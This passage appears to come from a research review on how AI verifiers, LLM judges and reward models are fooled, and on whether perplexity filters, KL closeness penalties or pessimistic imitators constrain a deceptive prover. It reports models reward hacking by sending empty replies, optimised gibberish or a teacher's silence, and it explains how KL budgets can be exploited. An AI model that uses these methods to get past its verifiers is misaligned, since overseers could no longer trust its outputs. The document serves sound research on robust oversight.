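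**Arguments that humans can't evaluate.** Requiring every argument to look like something an honest human would write excludes most arguments built on unfamiliar concepts. This removes the problem, but some of the excluded arguments may be correct, and Bowkis and colleagues think that making a superintelligent system safe may depend on them. A translator could perhaps restate some of them in familiar terms. But a familiar-looking summary of an argument that nobody can check might be worse than the original, because it gives readers less reason to be suspicious.

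Agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten papers each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a new model is safe. If their errors are independent, all ten will be wrong one time in ten billion. If they all depend on a single assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, all ten will be wrong one time in ten. Each paper could be identical to one a human might have written, so no test on single papers would reveal the correlation, though comparing whole collections of papers might.

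The body of the paper adds a fifth reason, the large volume of AI research, which also encourages hurried reviewing, and human-like prose doesn't help with that either.

Requiring the prover to be indistinguishable from honest writers mainly keeps it from writing strange text. The requirement barely affects the first and last reasons given in the abstract, which don't depend on any single text looking wrong.

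### From word problems to research

Most of these experiments used school mathematics, where a wrong answer nearly always means that some short step is false, and a patient reader with a calculator can find it. Recorded errors in research are often of other kinds, such as a missing case, an unstated condition or a citation of a false theorem, which grade-school solutions offer few chances to make. Experiments with a sneaky prover that can only corrupt arithmetic therefore provide little evidence about one that knows the literature and can look for a published lemma with a gap in it.

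The scoring also misses some errors. Kirchner and colleagues, Kim and Lee, and Zhou all graded a solution by its final answer, so a verifier trained on these labels would learn to accept a bad argument, such as Kempe's, if it reached the right answer.

It isn't clear whether the grade-school results overstate or understate how easily a prover can mislead a verifier on harder work. Contractors with a minute per solution may be worse checkers than referees with a month, and today's verifiers are far stronger than those of 2024. But provers have improved too, and a long proof gives them many more places to hide a flaw.

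The most encouraging result, that verifiers became harder to fool with each round, is also the hardest to apply elsewhere because it relied on an answer key. In every round, the researchers knew which of the sneaky prover's solutions were wrong and could show them to the next verifier with the right label. For an open problem in mathematics, experts might supply such labels slowly and at great expense. For the judgments that worry Bowkis and colleagues, such as how much a laboratory test reveals about a model's behaviour in the world, experts may disagree about the label or all get it wrong. A verifier trained on their labels would then learn to accept the errors they miss.

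## Experiments on what text filters and closeness penalties exclude

Developers considered the indistinguishability restriction because strange inputs fool learned judges, and many judges are still fooled. Researchers have measured how often this happens and how much filters and retraining reduce it. They have also tested closeness penalties and found that these allow some very odd behaviour.

### Empty answers and gibberish

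*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language-model judge can mark an empty answer as correct even when it has the right answer to compare it with. The researchers found this by accident when they were training a model on the verdicts of a judge that saw a reference answer to every question, and the training collapsed. The model had learned to send only a stock phrase that usually introduces a solution, and the judge kept marking it as correct.

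They then tried ten replies without content, some a single punctuation mark, on five sets of questions. On average, these replies were accepted 81% of the time by Llama 3 70B, 67% by Qwen2.5-72B, 15% by GPT-4o, 12% by Claude 4 and 6% by o1.

Fine-tuning a small Qwen model on 160,000 graded replies cut the share of the empty replies it accepted from 12.6% to 1.1%. When Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 replies to the training data that broke off after the first sentence and were labelled as wrong, the share fell to 0.1%. The model's agreement with human graders on ordinary replies barely changed.

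A ceiling on perplexity would probably not have helped here, because a stock opening phrase is ordinary text. A rule has to compare whole replies to exclude one that stops after the introduction, which honest writers rarely do.

Fooling a judge with gibberish takes an attacker more work, but a judge that handles random gibberish sensibly can still fail badly on gibberish found by search. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked reward models, which score replies for quality instead of accepting or rejecting them. Their main target, which ranked first on a public benchmark, gave random strings an average score of −3.4, and none of these beat GPT-5's answer to the same question. The researchers then trained a model to produce unreadable text that scored highly. In the stronger of two versions of the attack, its replies averaged 43.8, compared with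 17.5 for GPT-5's answers, and all 800 of them beat GPT-5. The attack used only the reward model's scores, without access to its internals.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, draws the same distinction. It concludes that whether a model can learn to trigger a verifier's errors matters more than how often the verifier errs. In one study, a model trained with the verdicts reversed on 40% of questions still scored 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% with correct verdicts. In another, the verifier accepted any reply containing a particular word. The model learned to use the word, and its real accuracy was 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

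### How far retraining helps

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, attacked three leading reward models and then tried to repair models of their own. They trained a model to find replies that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored low. Human judges rated these replies worse than ordinary ones in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the target. Each target had its own weakness, such as giving high scores to long replies with nonsense in the middle or to text without punctuation.

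To repair a reward model, they added about 1,000 of these replies to its training data as bad examples and retrained it from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. The whole process took three times as much computation as ordinary training. The search looks for disagreement between two reward models, so it misses replies that both overrate, which could easily include a well-written argument with one bad step.

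*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a small verifier for mathematics answers made it more accurate on a fixed test but easier to fool in some ways. Fine-tuning cut the success rate of gibberish from 21% to 11%, but raised that of misleading opening phrases from 22% to 35%. When the researchers trained another model on the fine-tuned verifier's verdicts, that model began after about 450 steps to produce single symbols and long stretches of meaningless text, which the verifier accepted.

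Verifiers that gave only a verdict, without writing out their reasoning first, resisted nearly all of these attacks, and one of them remained reliable through a full training run. This method suits comparing a final answer with an answer key, but it may be much less suitable for checking a long proof.

### How far filters help

A developer can put a filter in front of the judge instead of changing the judge itself. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested several filters on machine translation, where an attacker alters a poor translation to raise its score. The first column gives the share of attacks that still succeeded, and the second gives the share of honest replies that passed the filter.

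| Filter | Attacks that succeed | Honest replies accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 60% | 100% |
| Perplexity of the whole reply | 28% | 43% |
| Perplexity of each passage | 22% | 40% |
| A language model asked to spot manipulation | 27% | 67% |

Both perplexity filters at least halved the attacks, but they also rejected more than half of the honest replies. Asking a language model worked about as well against attacks and rejected fewer honest replies. The results varied widely between pairs of languages. The attackers didn't know about the filters, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

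How well a perplexity filter works depends on the attack. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested one on emails with hidden instructions for an AI assistant. The filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings and poorly against one that writes normal sentences. The researchers also warn that mathematics and computer code have high perplexity and might set off false alarms, which would be a serious drawback in a filter for proofs. Misleading inputs can also be fluent. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), people flagged 14% of replies tuned to please a judge as manipulated, compared with 12% of untouched replies.

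### An imitator is not the people it imitates

Unlike a filter, a closeness penalty lets the prover write anything, but penalizes it for departing from a reference model that imitates people. Cohen and colleagues asked whether an AI agent that stays close to a model imitating people whose behaviour we trust also stays close to those people. When the agent is a prover, the trusted people are honest writers and the reward is the verifier's approval.

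The first result can be shown with three coins. The first coin represents the people and never lands heads. The second represents the imitator and lands heads 0.5% of the time, because the limited number of tosses it learned from can't rule out heads. The third represents the prover, which copies the imitator exactly.

- The divergence of the people from the imitator is −log 0.995, or about 0.005 nats. Training makes this number small.
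- The divergence of the prover from the imitator is zero.
- The divergence of the prover from the people is infinite, because the prover sometimes does what the people never do.

Unlike distance on a map, KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so two distributions that are both close to a third can be far from each other. The prover also doesn't have to stop at 0.5%. If it landed heads every time, its KL divergence from the imitator would be log 200, or 5.3 nats, so a budget of that size would let it always do something that no honest person does.

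### Why more data helps so little

One might hope that with enough data an imitator would rule out everything people don't do. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that even an ideal imitator can't do this in new situations. This imitator considers every hypothesis about people's behaviour that a computer program can express. Each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's starting weight, and the imitator then adjusts the weights according to how well each hypothesis predicts the data. The argument runs as follows:

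1. Choose an event that has never happened but is simple to describe. For a prover, it might be the first question about some new kind of object.
2. Take any hypothesis the imitator holds. A second version of it predicts exactly the same behaviour until the event happens, and after that predicts whatever earns a nearly maximal reward.
3. The second version needs a slightly longer program, which has to describe the event, the reward and a search for a good strategy. If this takes D extra bits, the second version starts with at least 2^−D times the weight of the first.
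4. Both versions have made identical predictions so far, so no amount of past data has changed the ratio between them.
5. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives the high-reward behaviour a share of at least about 2^−D. A prover that adopts this behaviour has a divergence of at most about D × log 2 nats from the imitator.

This bound does not depend on the people's own behaviour, so the prover could act in such a way within its budget even if they never had. The bound also does not depend on how long the prover continues afterwards. More data helps only by using up the simple events, so that the next new one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of the shortest description of an event yet to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

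The theorem doesn't show that every KL limit is useless. A limit of 10 nats allows only 14 extra bits, and a program that searches for good strategies surely needs hundreds. 500 bits would require about 347 nats, so a fixed limit of 10 nats for a whole proof is well below the level at which the theorem guarantees that the prover can get around the limit. But if developers allow 0.1 nats per token, the prover has 347 nats after about 3,500 tokens. The theorem also concerns an ideal imitator that no computer can run, and real language models only roughly resemble it.

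Limiting total variation instead of KL divergence would be worse in one respect, even if the reference were the people themselves. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit the prover makes an action more likely only if that action maximises its reward. Moving 1% of the probability adds the same amount to the total variation whichever action receives it, so the prover does best by moving it to the action with the highest reward, however inhuman that action is. KL divergence increases more when the action is rarer in the reference.

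### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To test whether anything like this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student played by Mixtral, an open model from 2023. A small program rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. They gave the teacher a KL budget, measured from Mixtral, of either 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation, and built the limit into the network so that the teacher couldn't exceed it. They trained three teachers with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, but discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

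With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies, and the student then did the same. The rating program gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5, and many neutral replies in quick succession earned more than a few friendly ones. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more empty replies. With 10 nats, the teacher could not change the spacing or make sure that every reply was empty, but it used most of its budget to move toward the same behavior.

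The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to compare pairs of conversations. The table gives the share of pairs in which it preferred the teacher with the larger budget, counting plain Mixtral as having a budget of zero.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against plain Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against plain Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

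An imitator predicts that patterns will continue, so repeated empty turns add little to the closeness penalty. The teacher's first few empty turns raise the penalty, but Mixtral then predicts more of them, and further ones add almost nothing. Random strings keep raising it because each new token is hard to predict. A closeness penalty therefore works much better against random strings than against odd behaviour that is simple and repetitive. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty turns were at least as common as in shorter ones, although the divergence per token was lower.

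The teacher was probably further from real people than from Mixtral. A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that the reference shows once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues guess, without having measured it in the training data, that fewer than one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. The experiment also left part of the theory untested, because silence is simple whether or not it earns a high reward. Any reader would notice a silent teacher at once, so the result is a warning about relying on the penalty alone.

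### An imitator that assumes the worst

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps the hypotheses about how people act that the data still support reasonably well, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three such hypotheses give an action probabilities of 30%, 20% and 0%, the pessimistic imitator gives it 0%. Its probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system stops and asks a person for help.

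If one of the remaining hypotheses describes the people correctly, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. A prover's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the people, so any limit on its divergence from the imitator also applies to its divergence from the people. This closes the gap shown by the three coins. The system also asks for help less and less often, and the sum of the cubes of its probability of asking at each step, taken over all time, is finite.

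Nobody can build this imitator yet. The exact version has to consider every hypothesis a program can express, and Cohen and colleagues say that how to approximate it is an open question. Several separately trained models might stand in for the set of hypotheses, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every serious possibility.

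A working version would still do nothing about flaws in honest writing. It would also request help most often on new questions, which people most want an AI system to answer.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies pessimism to the judge instead, by training the reward model not to overrate unfamiliar replies. With an ordinary reward model, a system trained with a KL penalty did much better than one trained without it, but with the pessimistic reward model, the system did better without the penalty. If this also held for verifiers of arguments, developers could protect against strange text without requiring the prover to resemble honest writers. Familiar-looking flaws would remain a problem, because this training targets only the overrating of unfamiliar text.

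### Choosing the best of many filtered samples

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied best-of-n sampling with a safety filter. The filter removes replies it classifies as harmful, and the remaining reply with the highest reward-model score becomes the output. Some harmful replies pass the filter, much as some flawed proofs pass a verifier. The researchers asked whether selecting by reward score makes these harmful replies more common among the outputs.

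In a simulation, about 2.5% of the replies that passed the filter were harmful, and the reward model made larger errors on harmful replies than on safe ones. The procedure returned a harmful reply about 2% of the time with one sample and 99.96% of the time with 8,192 samples. With that many samples, the highest-scoring reply was nearly always a harmful one that the reward model had badly overrated.

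Staying close to the filtered samples limits this effect. Take the replies that a procedure returns, and let C be the average number of times likelier each one is than it was among the filtered samples. If a fraction κ of the filtered samples is harmful, the procedure returns a harmful reply with a probability of at most

κ + √((C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ))

For κ = 1% and C = 2, this is about 11%, however many samples the procedure draws. A procedure that makes no choice has C = 1 and an error rate of κ. Closeness can keep the selection from raising the error rate, but it can't remove the harmful replies that the filter has let through.

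With real models, the effect was smaller and depended on the reward model. Wachi and colleagues used 714 requests designed to draw out harmful answers, with up to 256 replies to each. A second classifier decided which replies were harmful. With one reward model, the share of chosen replies that were harmful rose from 9.1% with a single sample to 13.4% with 256. With another, it fell to 6.8%. A version that stayed closer to the filtered samples lowered the share only to 8.7% with the second reward model, because the limit also weakened selection that was reducing harm.

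Zhang and colleagues had got the second reward model to score gibberish above GPT-5's answers. The same model made results safer when choosing among ordinary samples from a language model. The tasks differ too much for a controlled comparison, but the contrast is the best evidence for the restriction, because a judge that fails completely against free search can still be useful when it scores only normal text.

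### What each rule keeps out

The table lists what each form of the restriction excludes. "Tuned strings" are unreadable inputs that an attacker has optimised against one verifier. "Inhuman styles" are readable but odd, like text without punctuation or a teacher's silence.

| Rule | Random gibberish | Tuned strings | Inhuman styles | Frequent flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity ceiling | mostly excluded | excluded unless predictable | excluded only if hard to predict | allowed |
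| Same support as honest writers | excluded | excluded | excluded if no honest writer uses them | allowed |
| Density-ratio or KL limit, measured from honest writers | excluded | excluded | limited by how often honest writers use them | limited |
| KL limit, measured from an imitator | nearly always excluded | nearly always excluded if long and hard to predict | allowed if simple and repetitive | limited, relative to the imitator's flaws |
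| Total variation limit of 5% | up to 5% of replies | up to 5% of replies | up to 5 points more than honest writers | up to 5 points more than honest writers |

Only the last column concerns subtle errors, and even where a rule limits them, the limit may be too loose to help.

Strings tuned to one judge often fail against another. Bukharin and colleagues found that their attacks transferred weakly or not at all between the reward models they tested. A second verifier of a different kind might therefore catch many of these strings without restricting the prover. Ordinary-looking wrong answers, such as those that got past Zhou's panel of three models, transfer much better.

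### Correct arguments that look wrong

Any rule that rejects text for being unlike human writing will also reject some correct arguments. The perplexity filters for translations rejected more than half of the honest replies, even though those replies weren't unusual. Gupta and Joshi report a similar problem with programs that compare answers with an answer key. In an audit of 226,000 replies that such a program had rejected, 38.5% were correct, and most of these were rejected for their language, format or notation.

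In another study in the survey, a verifier without an answer key rejected 0.6% of the correct answers to the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. The study tested an ordinary verifier, not a resemblance rule, so it doesn't measure how many good proofs such a rule would reject. But it suggests that the losses could be concentrated on hard problems, where a strong prover is most useful.

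A KL limit restricts rare good arguments in the same way as flawed ones, so we can calculate the loss. Suppose honest writers find a correct proof of some hard claim once in 10,000 attempts, and an AI system can find one every time. A limit of 1 nat would let the system send a correct proof in only about 16% of its replies, and a limit of 4.6 nats in about 57%. Yet when b is 1%, a limit of 4.6 nats lets an adversary send an accepted flaw every time. If correct proofs are rarer than accepted flaws, the limit restricts a capable honest prover more than a dishonest one.

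AI systems already produce correct proofs that no person would write. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, which would take about twelve years to read at ten lines a minute, eight hours a day, 220 days a year. Honest human writers would practically never produce such a proof, so a strict comparison with their work would exclude it. In this case the loss would be easy to avoid, because a program can check every line and nobody needs the proof to look human.

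The restrictions therefore mainly harm unusual arguments in ordinary prose, for which no such program exists. With Kim and Lee's split between a solver and a translator, a developer could restrict only the translator and keep the correct arguments that have a familiar-looking version. Nobody seems to have tested how many proofs of new results in research mathematics have such a version.
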